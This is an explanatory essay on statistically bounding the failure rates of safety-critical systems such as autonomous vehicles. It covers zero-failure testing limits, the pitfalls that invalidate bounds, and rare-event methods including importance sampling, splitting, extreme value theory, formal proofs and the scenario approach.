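In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers asked whether testing could ever show that a system meets the failure limits aviation sets for its most critical systems. In a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. A single failure hardly distinguishes such a system from one ten times worse. To have at most a 5% chance of rejecting the good system and a 1% chance of accepting the worse one, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take an average of 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

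Butler and Finelli assume that testers run the system under actual operating conditions and see only whether it failed, and that the chance of failure per input is constant. They point out that if that chance changed during a mission, testers would need even more time because they would have to measure it separately at each stage.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach much the same answer by a Bayesian route. They start from a prior meant to represent complete ignorance of the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further *t* hours is then

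*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. A system must have run for 10⁹ hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting another 10⁹. For Butler and Finelli's ten-hour mission, the formula requires about 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, the same order of magnitude as their figure.

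This result also assumes a constant failure rate, and Littlewood and Strigini explicitly set aside doubts about whether the tests resemble real use. Their other assumption is that the assessor starts with no prior belief about the failure rate. An assessor might hope to relax this assumption by counting evidence from before the tests. But they calculate that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours from a 1,000-hour test must already practically believe in that figure before testing.

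Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem. In the tests of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examine, the ratio of total test time to estimated mean time to failure grew from 22 after 40 failures to about 70 after 130. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an experiment in which each repair made a program more reliable. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

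Redundancy helps only if the copies fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that three separately written programs, each wrong on one input in a million and voting once a second, would together fail about once in 10⁸ hours if their errors were independent. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Testing for independence at very low failure rates takes as long as testing the whole system.

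Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure within 1.3 years, even at the strictest limit. They thought the exception was of little use for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. The van's braking, with one demand every two hours, is much closer to the exception if engineers can reproduce a demand in a fast test.

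The two papers rule out testing as proof of extremely low failure rates, but not of moderate ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need a lower failure rate must add separate safety mechanisms. The van has the same limit, which about 30,000 tests without a failure can support. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He also argues that anyone who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

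Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.00 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. When they wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) later put Waymo's total above 20 million.

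The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if no one dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculate how far a fleet must drive when some failures occur.

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
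| Own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the distances in the last row, a fleet that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing. At 5 billion miles, its chance would be 50%. For a fleet only 5% safer, the distance for deaths rises to 215 billion miles, because a smaller difference between the two rates is harder to detect.

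Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, and the human rate as exactly known. They admit that the second assumption is favourable. The human rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and official records miss many injuries and crashes. The first assumption is doubtful for deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Zhao and colleagues call constant, independent failure an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, but only for a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions. In a 2021 talk, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini notes that manufacturers keep updating their vehicles and asks whether an upgraded one must start again with no experience, as it must on a strict reading of the bound.

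### What breaks the arithmetic

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent draws from the operational distribution and that someone notices every failure. If either assumption is false, the bound can be far too low, and nothing in the formula will show it.

The van's failure rate rose to twice the limit when evening deliveries brought the night share of its demands to 20%. In 30,000 tests with that share of night driving, it would fail about six times on average and have a 0.2% chance of passing. If the testers worked only by day, when the van fails once in 100,000 demands, it would have a 74% chance of passing. The resulting bound would be correct for daytime driving but would not cover night driving. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure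 measured in one environment into a figure for another.

Correlated tests provide less information than the same number of independent tests. Strigini points out that failures caused by software bugs or imperfect machine learning tend to happen with high probability in specific situations. Suppose the van always misses cyclists at a certain kind of junction, and one junction in 1,000 is of that kind. Testers who brake once at each of 3,000 randomly chosen junctions have a 95% chance of finding the fault. If they instead brake 30 times at each of 100 junctions, they run the same number of tests but have only a 10% chance of finding it.

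Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If tests come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

and the effective number of tests is *n* divided by the design effect. For 3,000 tests in groups of 30 with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9 and the effective number is 769. The rule of three then gives about 4 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. With ρ = 1, as at the junctions, the effective number is 100 and the bound is 3 in 100.

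The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide for zero-failure bounds. An assessor who has seen no failures also cannot estimate how strongly failures cluster, so ρ has to be estimated from other evidence, such as failures of an earlier version. The safe course is to count each group as one test, which fails if anything in it fails. This requires no value for ρ, but the groups must still be independent.

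Missed failures weaken the bound. If a checker, human or automatic, detects only a share *s* of failures, the tests bound *s* × *p*, so the bound on *p* is 3/(*sn*). With a checker that catches 80% of failures, 2,995 tests with no detected failures support a limit of 1 in 800. Police and insurance records can miss a much larger share. Kalra and Paddock compare 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles with an estimated true figure of 382, which implies that about half of all crashes go unreported.

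An assessor can measure *s* by planting known failures among the tests. But by the same zero-failure bound, a checker that catches all 30 planted failures might still miss up to 9.5% of failures of that kind. The failures that matter most may be of another kind. If the checker relies on the same camera as the van, both may miss the same cyclist, and no number of further tests will reveal the failure.

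Choosing which result to report can undermine even a test that meets all the other conditions. Suppose there are 20 versions of the van's software, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the maker reports only that version's result, the bound looks sound but provides little assurance. One remedy is to divide the 5% by 20 before testing starts, which raises the factor from 3.00 to 5.99 and doubles the number of tests. Another is to pick the best version and retest it on 2,995 new demands, for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

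A developer can also select by deciding when to stop testing. Suppose the plan is to run 2,995 tests and, if exactly one fails, to continue to 4,742, the number that allows for one failure. Each number is correct for a test of fixed length, but under this combined plan a system at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time. Further checks of the accumulating data would raise that percentage. A developer also cannot repair the fault behind a failure and then drop the failure from the count. As Littlewood and Strigini warn, a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. The repaired system is a new one, so its count of clean tests starts at zero.

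## Can rare failures be measured with fewer tests?

Measuring a rare failure rate takes many more tests than showing that it lies below a limit. About 3 million tests without a failure support a limit of one in a million. In *n* tests at failure rate *p*, the number of failures averages *np* and typically varies by √(*np*), so the relative standard error is about 1/√(*np*). Reducing this to 10% takes 100 failures, which means 10⁸ tests if the failure rate is one in a million. A simulator that ran one braking test a second would need three years, or thirty for a van ten times as safe. This problem has been called the "curse of rarity", because nearly all the data come from occasions when nothing went wrong.

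Several methods reduce the number of tests needed to measure rare failures. They work mainly in simulation, where a tester can choose the situation or rerun it with small changes, so they do not remove the differences between the simulator and real roads.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester runs dangerous situations more often than they occur in use and then corrects for having done so. Let P(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in use, *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests, and *f*(*x*) 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate from *n* tests is

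(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) *w*(*xᵢ*), with *w*(*x*) = P(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

The weight *w* is small for situations the tester has made more common. Multiplying each failure by its weight cancels the distortion, so the average over many repetitions is the failure rate in use.

Suppose the delivery van's brakes fail only on black ice. The van meets ice on one demand in 10,000 and fails on one in 100 of those, so its failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per demand. The tester runs 20,000 simulated demands, drawing half from ordinary use and placing the other half on ice. About 100 of them fail. Ice is about 5,000 times as common in these tests as in ordinary use, so each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶. Its standard error is about 10%, the same as from 100 million plain tests.

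The reduction in tests depends on the tester already knowing that ice is dangerous and how rare it is. If ice is three times as common as the tester believes, the estimate will be a third of what it should be, and further tests will not correct it.

Ideally, the tester would draw only tests that fail, in proportion to how often each kind of failure occurs. Every test would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so one test would give that rate exactly. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing the failure rate, but some methods approach it in steps. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes one, the cross-entropy method. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as bell curves, and fits one to a mild event that occurs fairly often, such as stopping within two metres of a cyclist. The tester then uses samples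 from the fitted curve to help fit the next one to a rarer event, and repeats this until the event is a collision.

### Splitting and subset simulation

Splitting, also called subset simulation, breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For the van,

P(collision) = P(gap below 2 m) × P(gap below 1 m, given below 2 m) × … × P(collision, given the smallest gap).

If six steps each have a probability of one in ten, the probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁶. If all runs were independent, measuring this product to within 10% would take about 5,400 runs per step, or 32,400 in total.

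Runs that already satisfy the condition are hard to get. After the first step, the tester keeps the runs that came within two metres, copies them, and makes small random changes to each copy, such as slightly harder braking by the car ahead. An acceptance rule discards copies that no longer come within two metres and keeps the rest in the right proportions. Because the copies resemble their originals, they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Arief and colleagues report that the method is unbiased and close to optimal under ideal conditions, but they knew of no efficiency proof that accounts for the copying.

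Splitting also needs a score that worsens gradually as failure approaches. When a van brakes late, the gap between it and the cyclist shrinks steadily before a collision. If its camera sometimes misses a cyclist altogether, there may be no intermediate stage. The runs with the smallest gaps then come from late braking, and copying them shifts testing away from the camera fault.

### Extrapolating from near misses

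Extreme value theory lets an assessor estimate the chance of an event that has not yet occurred. Hydrologists use it to plan for floods higher than any on record. For the van, the assessor could record the margin of every stop, meaning the distance available minus the distance needed. A negative margin means a collision. The assessor would then take only the stops with margins below some threshold, such as one metre, and fit a curve to how far below the threshold they fall.

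The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem gives the shape of that curve. As the threshold becomes more extreme, the chance that a stop falls short of it by more than *y* approaches

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ).

Say that 100 of 10,000 stops have margins below one metre, and that σ is 10 centimetres. A collision means falling short by a full metre. The estimated failure rate depends heavily on ξ:

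| ξ | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish a van that never collides from one that collides on about one demand in 100,000.

In its basic form, the theorem requires the stops to be independent draws from one distribution, with a tail regular enough for its extremes to settle into a limiting shape. Most familiar continuous distributions qualify, but some distributions of counts do not. The theorem also describes only a limit, so it does not guarantee that one metre is extreme enough for the curve to fit. If the camera misses one cyclist in 100,000, the near misses in 10,000 stops will almost certainly all come from late braking. The fitted curve may then describe late braking very well but leave out most of the collisions.

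### Training traffic to cause crashes

A tester may not know in advance which situations are dangerous, especially in traffic, where a crash can depend on what several drivers do over several seconds. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained simulated traffic to find such situations. The surrounding cars drove normally most of the time and made a hostile manoeuvre only at selected moments. The best-known version of the method appeared in *Nature* as *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Shuo Feng and Henry Liu, who co-wrote that paper, later worked with He on the article that proposes provable probabilistic safety.

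The 2023 study started with a traffic model built from records of real driving. A neural network learned when to change the behaviour of a surrounding car, and with what probability. It learned by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, because most moments were not close to a crash and the network learned nothing from them. Feng and colleagues therefore removed those moments and joined up the rest, a method they called dense learning. In a trial where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 80.5% of the drives and 99.3% of the time steps, and the network began to learn.

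Traffic that always causes the same rare kind of crash gives a poor estimate because it provides little information about the kinds that occur in real use. The researchers therefore derived the reward from the variance of the estimate. Each crash brought a penalty equal to the product of two weights, one for the traffic under training and one for the traffic that had generated the drive. On average, this penalty equals the only part of the variance that the network can change. A crash has a large weight if normal traffic causes it much more often than the trained traffic does, so the network learns to make such crashes more common.

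To keep the estimate unbiased, Feng and colleagues divided the natural probability of each manoeuvre by its probability in the trained traffic, and multiplied these ratios over the whole drive to get the weight of a crash. This works if every crash that can happen in natural traffic can also happen in the trained traffic. They tested until the 90% confidence interval extended 30% either side of the estimate:

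| Setting | Plain tests needed | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

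On the test tracks, a real Lincoln drove among virtual cars. Nobody drove the 25 million ordinary tests, so the largest speed-ups compare a measured number of tests with a calculated one.

In the first setting, the trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as normal traffic but sped up testing by a factor of only 2,100, because the crashes had unequal weights and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the average. Reaching this precision took about 290 crashes with the trained traffic, compared with about 30 in plain testing.

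For this setting, the researchers also ran 234 million plain simulated drives, and the two crash rates agreed. At the measured rate, those drives would contain only about 37 crashes, which is enough to detect an estimate that is ten times too low, but not one that misses a tenth of all crashes. For a much safer car, this check would require too many drives to be practical. The tests varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, leaving out other factors such as weather.

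In the same study, the researchers also trained a version of the network on drives that its own traffic had generated. The crash rate rose steadily during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting traffic produced estimates below the true crash rate. The researchers avoided this problem by using a fixed traffic policy to generate the training drives.

### An estimate that is ten times too low

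Suppose the van has a second fault that nobody knows about. Its camera sometimes misses a cyclist riding in front of a low sun, which causes failures on nine demands in a million. Adding the ice failures brings the true failure rate to 10⁻⁵. The tester, who knows only about ice, runs the same 20,000 tests as before.

Only the 10,000 ordinary demands can reveal the sun fault, and there is a 91% chance that none of them does. In that case, the tester sees about 100 ice failures and reports a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 10%. The estimate is ten times too low, but the standard error doesn't reflect this because the tester calculates it from the same results, which include no sun failures.

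In the other 9% of cases, at least one test fails because of the sun. Ordinary demands are half as common in the tests as in use, so that failure has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁴, ten times too high. The method is unbiased because the estimates average 10⁻⁵ over all repetitions, but no single set of tests gives an estimate close to that value. A tester who got the high estimate might well discard it as an outlier.

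Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider a condition *X* that follows a standard bell curve and a system that fails if *X* is very high or very low. The tester moves the centre of the bell curve to the high threshold. With thresholds of 4.75 and −4.29, the probability of failure is about 10⁻⁶ on the high side and 9 × 10⁻⁶ on the low side, but the tester would need more than 10¹⁸ draws, on average, to see one failure on the low side. As the thresholds become more extreme, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the error the tester calculates from the data almost certainly stays modest.

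Their experiments show the same effect in standard methods. In an example with two separate failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region. It underestimated the probability by about half, even though its reported relative error was below 5% for most of the range. Splitting underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%. The cross-entropy method performed well with two bell curves, but a tester would have to know that two were needed.

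More recent methods search more efficiently but do not remove this risk. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) replaces a slow simulator with a faster approximation, and refines the approximation where the sampler finds the most important failures. A region that neither the approximation nor the sampler has revealed therefore gets no refinement. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare language model outputs, calls this problem "under-coverage".

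### From an estimate to a certified bound

An estimate from an efficient sampler comes close to the true failure rate if the sampler has covered all the important ways to fail, but a certified bound has to hold even if the sampler has missed some. The assessor can get a certified bound by making an assumption about where failures can occur, or by continuing to test ordinary demands, which takes more tests.

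Arief and colleagues take the first route. They assume that if the system fails under some conditions, it also fails under any conditions that are at least as extreme in every respect. For the van, the conditions might be speed and slipperiness. If it stops safely at 30 miles per hour on a wet road, it must also stop safely at 20 on a dry one. Each safe test therefore rules out failures in a whole block of milder conditions.

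The method has two stages. In the first, a neural network learns to separate safe conditions from unsafe ones using test results from any sampler. The researchers adjust its cut-off until it labels nothing safe outside the cleared blocks, so the region it labels unsafe contains every real failure, along with some safe conditions. In the second stage, they find the most likely point in each part of this region and use importance sampling around all of those points to estimate the region's probability, which cannot be lower than the failure rate. The bound is still valid if the first sample is poor, but it is looser.

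One drawback of the method is that its bounds can be loose. A simpler version, which used the cleared blocks without a neural network, gave bounds up to a hundred times looser in the two-region example. But the method can still be fast. In a simulation of one car following another, Arief and colleagues calculate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

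The assumption is the larger drawback. It would fail for a van whose emergency braking ignores slowly approaching objects, because a milder situation would then be more dangerous. Arief and colleagues describe their driving example as only close to meeting the assumption, so the guarantee does not strictly apply there. They also assume that the conditions follow bell curves, although they expect the method to extend to similar distributions. Their "relaxed efficiency certificate" describes how slowly the number of runs grows as failures become rarer, but not how many runs a particular van needs. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) presents the same kind of certificate.

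Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, take the second route and give a bound that holds for a stated number of runs. They draw a share α of the tests from the region they suspect and the rest from the operational distribution, an arrangement known as a defensive mixture. The ice tests were of this kind, with α = ½. No weight can then exceed *W* = 1/(1 − α), however badly the tester has guessed. With *N* tests, the failure rate is at most

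*Z̄* + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β)/(3(*N* − 1)),

where *Z̄* is the average weighted result, *V* is its sample variance, and β is the accepted chance that the bound is too low.

The last term allows for failures that no test has revealed. For the van's 20,000 tests and 95% confidence, it is about 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the other two terms are negligible by comparison. So the same data give an estimate of 10⁻⁶ and a bound of about 9 in 10,000. The bound correctly exceeds the true rate of 10⁻⁵, but it is too high to show that the van meets even its limit of one in 10,000.

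The last term remains even when no test fails. At α = ½ and 95% confidence it is about 17/*N*, so supporting a limit of one in a million takes at least 17 million runs, nearly six times the 3 million clean tests that plain sampling needs. A zero-failure bound based only on the ordinary half of the tests would be 6/*N*, so most of the extra runs come from using the general formula. For very low limits, targeted testing with this bound takes more runs than plain testing.

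Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on more common failures, using a cruise control with a failure rate of about 0.8% and a simulated quadcopter that failed to stay within a range of heights in about 1.37% of runs. With a million quadcopter runs and a one-in-a-million chance of a misleading result, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The bound held even though their model of the dangerous region missed some failures, because the rest of the tests covered the whole distribution.

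They also argue that the gap between their bound and the true rate can shrink in proportion to 1/*N*, compared with 1/√*N* for plain sampling. In the cruise control results, the gap shrank nearly as fast as 1/*N*. But the argument requires the variance to vanish, which happens only as α approaches 1, and the cap on the weights then grows without limit.

One of the researchers works at the assurance company DNV, whose plain-language account of the method, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, suggests that targeted sampling gives stronger evidence "when failures are rare and informative surrogate guidance is available". A failure rate of 1% is low in everyday testing, but it is 10,000 times higher than one in a million. The experiments therefore support the claim for moderate failure rates but do not show whether it holds at the limits that safety-critical systems have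 to meet. DNV adds that the bound depends on a realistic simulator and the right operating distribution.

Importance sampling can give a low upper bound on the failure rate if other evidence rules out failures in the rest of the operational distribution. If the tester could show that the van fails only on ice, the 100 failures in 10,000 ice tests would put an upper bound of 1.2% on its failure rate there, at 95% confidence. Multiplying by the frequency of ice would give an overall bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. At one test a second, the ice tests would take less than three hours.

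## What can formal proof and calibration add to sampling?

The ice tests could support a bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ only if other evidence showed that the van never fails except on ice. Formal proof can sometimes supply such evidence. He and colleagues propose dividing all situations into two parts. In the *verified region*, Ω, engineers prove that no failure can occur, and outside it they test. The system meets the boundary if

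*f*(*x*) = 0 for every *x* in Ω, and *w* × *r* < θ,

where *w* is the share of demands that fall outside Ω and *r* is the failure rate among those demands.

Suppose engineers prove that the van always stops in time on dry, level roads at up to 30 miles per hour, and 99% of demands arise in those conditions. They run 100,000 tests in the other 1% and see no failures. By the zero-failure bound, *r* is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, so the overall failure rate is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling would need about 10 million clean tests to support the same bound. Only about 100,000 of those would fall outside Ω, and the proof already rules out failure in the other 9.9 million.

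The 1% is an estimate and needs an upper bound. Suppose it comes from 10,000 recorded demands, of which 100 lay outside Ω. If the engineers divide the 5% risk of a misleading result equally between *w* and *r*, the two bounds are about 1.2% and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the overall bound rises to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. The increase is modest because sorting recorded demands requires no braking tests, so the engineers can use a large sample.

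Putting a situation in Ω by mistake can do far more harm. The proof for dry roads has to assume some minimum grip. If spilled diesel makes the road too slippery for the van to stop in one in 100,000 of the supposedly dry demands, the failure rate rises by about 10⁻⁵, more than 30 times the original bound. No test will find these failures, because the engineers test only outside Ω.

It is also hard to make Ω large. Bensalem and colleagues note that methods for proving how a neural network responds to disturbed inputs can handle either only small networks or only a few changing inputs. He and colleagues suggest describing situations with fewer variables, such as distances and speeds instead of pixels, and accept that this may leave out some corner cases. Missing those cases is a serious problem because the split allows no failures inside Ω. A proof about distances and speeds takes the cyclist's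 position as given, so it would place a dry road with a low sun inside Ω even though the van's camera sometimes misses cyclists in those conditions.

### Which errors the split reduces

In the supplement to their article, He and colleagues present a theorem (Theorem 2) that the split reduces the overall error in estimating residual risk. They consider sampling error and two modelling errors, one from simulating the system and one from simulating its surroundings.

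For the sampling error, they show that *n* tests outside Ω provide as much information as *n*/*w* ordinary tests, and conclude that the error must be smaller. The theorem is correct only if "error" means expected error. With *w* at 1%, the standard error falls by a factor of about ten, but the error in a particular set of tests can still be larger. Suppose the van's true failure rate is 10⁻⁷. In 100,000 ordinary tests, it has a 99% chance of never failing, which would make the estimate zero and the error 10⁻⁷. In 100,000 tests outside Ω, it fails once on average, but it has an 8% chance of failing three or more times, which would make the estimate wrong by at least 2 × 10⁻⁷.

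The proof leaves both modelling errors unchanged, because the van never fails inside Ω and so that region contributed nothing to them. If a simulator makes ice less slippery than it is, a proof about dry roads will not correct the result. The theorem also assumes that *w* is about the same in the simulator as on the road. If the simulator puts 1% of demands outside Ω and the true figure is 2%, the bound is half what it should be.

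The split does make modelling easier, as He and colleagues note, because engineers need an accurate simulation of only the 1% of use that lies outside Ω.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate lets engineers bound the chance of reaching an unsafe state without tracing every path the system might take. They look for a function *B* of the system's state that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose *B* starts at γ and, from any safe state, rises by at most *c* per step on average. Then

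P(the system becomes unsafe within *T* steps) ≤ γ + *cT*.

This holds because, if we freeze each run when it becomes unsafe, the average final value of *B* is at most γ + *cT*, and every unsafe run adds at least 1 to the total being averaged.

Suppose the van's steering halves its distance from the centre of its lane at each step, while bumps and wind push it sideways by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A distance of 1 metre is unsafe. If *B* is the square of the distance in metres and the van starts in the centre, γ is 0 and *c* is 10⁻⁴, so the chance of an unsafe drift within 100 steps is at most 1%. This holds for any disturbances with that average and spread. If engineers also assume that the disturbances follow a bell curve, they can use the fourth power of the distance instead. Then *c* is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ and the bound is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, nearly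 3,000 times lower. The improvement depends on an assumption about how rare large disturbances are, which a short series of measurements cannot establish.

The method also requires equations for how the system moves, and nobody has these for everything a camera might see. When engineers cannot check the condition on *B* for every state, they can check it on a random sample, but this gives only a statistical guarantee. Such proofs can also be conservative. In an example from He and colleagues, one kind of certificate shows that a system in a given set of safe states will very probably still be there at the next step. It treats every state outside that set as unsafe, although many may be harmless.

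### Statistical model checking

In statistical model checking, engineers describe the system and its surroundings as a set of states with a probability for each move between them. A computer generates random runs of this model and checks each one against a rule, such as "the van stops before it reaches the cyclist". The engineers then use the number of runs that break the rule to bound the probability of breaking it, with a standard method such as Clopper-Pearson. If the model is small enough, a program can calculate that probability exactly, without sampling.

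These runs are much quicker than tests of a real van or a detailed simulation, so the method can do enough of them to bound low failure rates. But the bound applies to the model, not to the van itself. Suppose the van's camera has four chances to spot a cyclist and misses each with a probability of 10%. If the misses are independent, it misses all four on one demand in 10,000. If a low sun also makes it miss all four together on one demand in 1,000, the true rate is about 11 in 10,000. If the model leaves out the sun, even a billion runs will still give a rate of about one in 10,000. He and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down all the transition probabilities for open traffic, and warn that a simplified model broad enough to cover every case will give a bound too high to be useful.

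### The scenario approach

Engineers who judge a design on the same data they used to create it usually get too favourable a result. The scenario approach, a method from control engineering, corrects for this without a separate set of tests. Engineers draw *N* situations, called scenarios, independently from one distribution, and choose the best design that meets a requirement in all of them. They then find the smallest group of scenarios that would have led to the same design on its own. If this group has *k* members, the chance that the design violates the requirement in a new scenario is at most 1 − *t*, with confidence 1 − β, where *t* lies between 0 and 1 and solves

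(β/*N*) Σ (from *m* = *k* to *N* − 1) C(*m*, *k*) *t*ᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(*N*, *k*) *t*ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

The size of the group matters because a new scenario can violate the requirement only if it would have changed the design. If very few existing scenarios influenced the design, a new one probably would not either.

*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) applies the method to a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft. Seven numbers that describe the aircraft's response are uncertain. The researchers drew 2,000 combinations of them and found the controller with the lowest guaranteed value of a measure that combines deviations from steady flight with the effort of correcting them. Four scenarios were enough to determine the design, so the chance of violating the requirement is at most about 1.5%, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁷. At the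 same confidence, 2,000 fresh scenarios without a violation would give a bound of 0.8%. Using the same scenarios for design and certification therefore roughly doubles the bound but avoids the need for a second set.

The paper's new result is a bound for properties that engineers consider only after finishing the design. Carè and colleagues asked how often the cost would exceed 80% of the guaranteed figure. In 71 of the 2,000 scenarios, the controller failed a condition that ensures a cost below this level. Adding the four scenarios that determined the design gives *k* = 75 and an upper bound of about 6.9% on the probability of exceeding it.

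The method doesn't require knowing the distribution, but its guarantee applies only to the distribution that produced the scenarios. Here the researchers drew each of the seven numbers evenly from an interval, so the 1.5% is a share of hypothetical aircraft spread evenly across those intervals. A real fleet might be concentrated where the controller does worst. Low limits also require many scenarios. With four determining scenarios and the same confidence, a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 300,000.

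### Combining proofs and tests of components

A van's brakes, sensors and control software may each need a different kind of evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such evidence into one bound for the whole system. Engineers write a contract for each component, stating what it guarantees under a given assumption. For example, a contract might state that the laser measures distance to within a given error if there is no rain or snow. Engineers then support each contract with a formal proof or simulated tests, or explicitly assume that it holds.

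If one contract holds with a probability of at least *p*₁ and another with at least *p*₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1,

because in the worst case the two never fail at the same time. The confidence levels multiply, so two bounds at 99.9% give a combined confidence of 99.8%. This requires the evidence to be independent, but at such high levels the requirement hardly matters, since simply adding the two 0.1% risks gives practically the same answer. The approach also helps with software updates, because engineers have to repeat the proof or tests only for the components that changed.

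In the researchers' main example, an emergency braking system estimates the distance to the car ahead as the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if the air is clear. The camera relies on machine learning and has no guarantee. When the radar and laser are within their stated conditions, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate too, whatever the camera reports. The researchers proved this in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof covered 35% of situations, so they could use all the simulated tests on the other 65%.

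The tool draws situations from the whole distribution, counts each one covered by the proof as a success without simulating it, and simulates the rest. A single Clopper-Pearson bound then covers the full set, so *w* doesn't need a separate bound. The van's engineers could do the same by drawing 10 million demands and simulating only the 100,000 or so outside Ω.

After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues could guarantee that the braking system keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% from testing it as a whole. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall, the proof covered 53% of situations and the guarantee rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. This is about the improvement one would expect, because the same number of simulations can sample the remaining half of situations about twice as densely.

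The braking result is harder to explain. Skipping 35% of situations makes the same amount of testing go only about 1.5 times as far, yet the researchers report that their method achieved more in 15 minutes than ordinary testing did in eight hours. One possible reason is that the simulated sensors sometimes made errors even in their stated conditions. Ordinary tests would count the resulting failures, whereas the combined analysis assumes they never happen.

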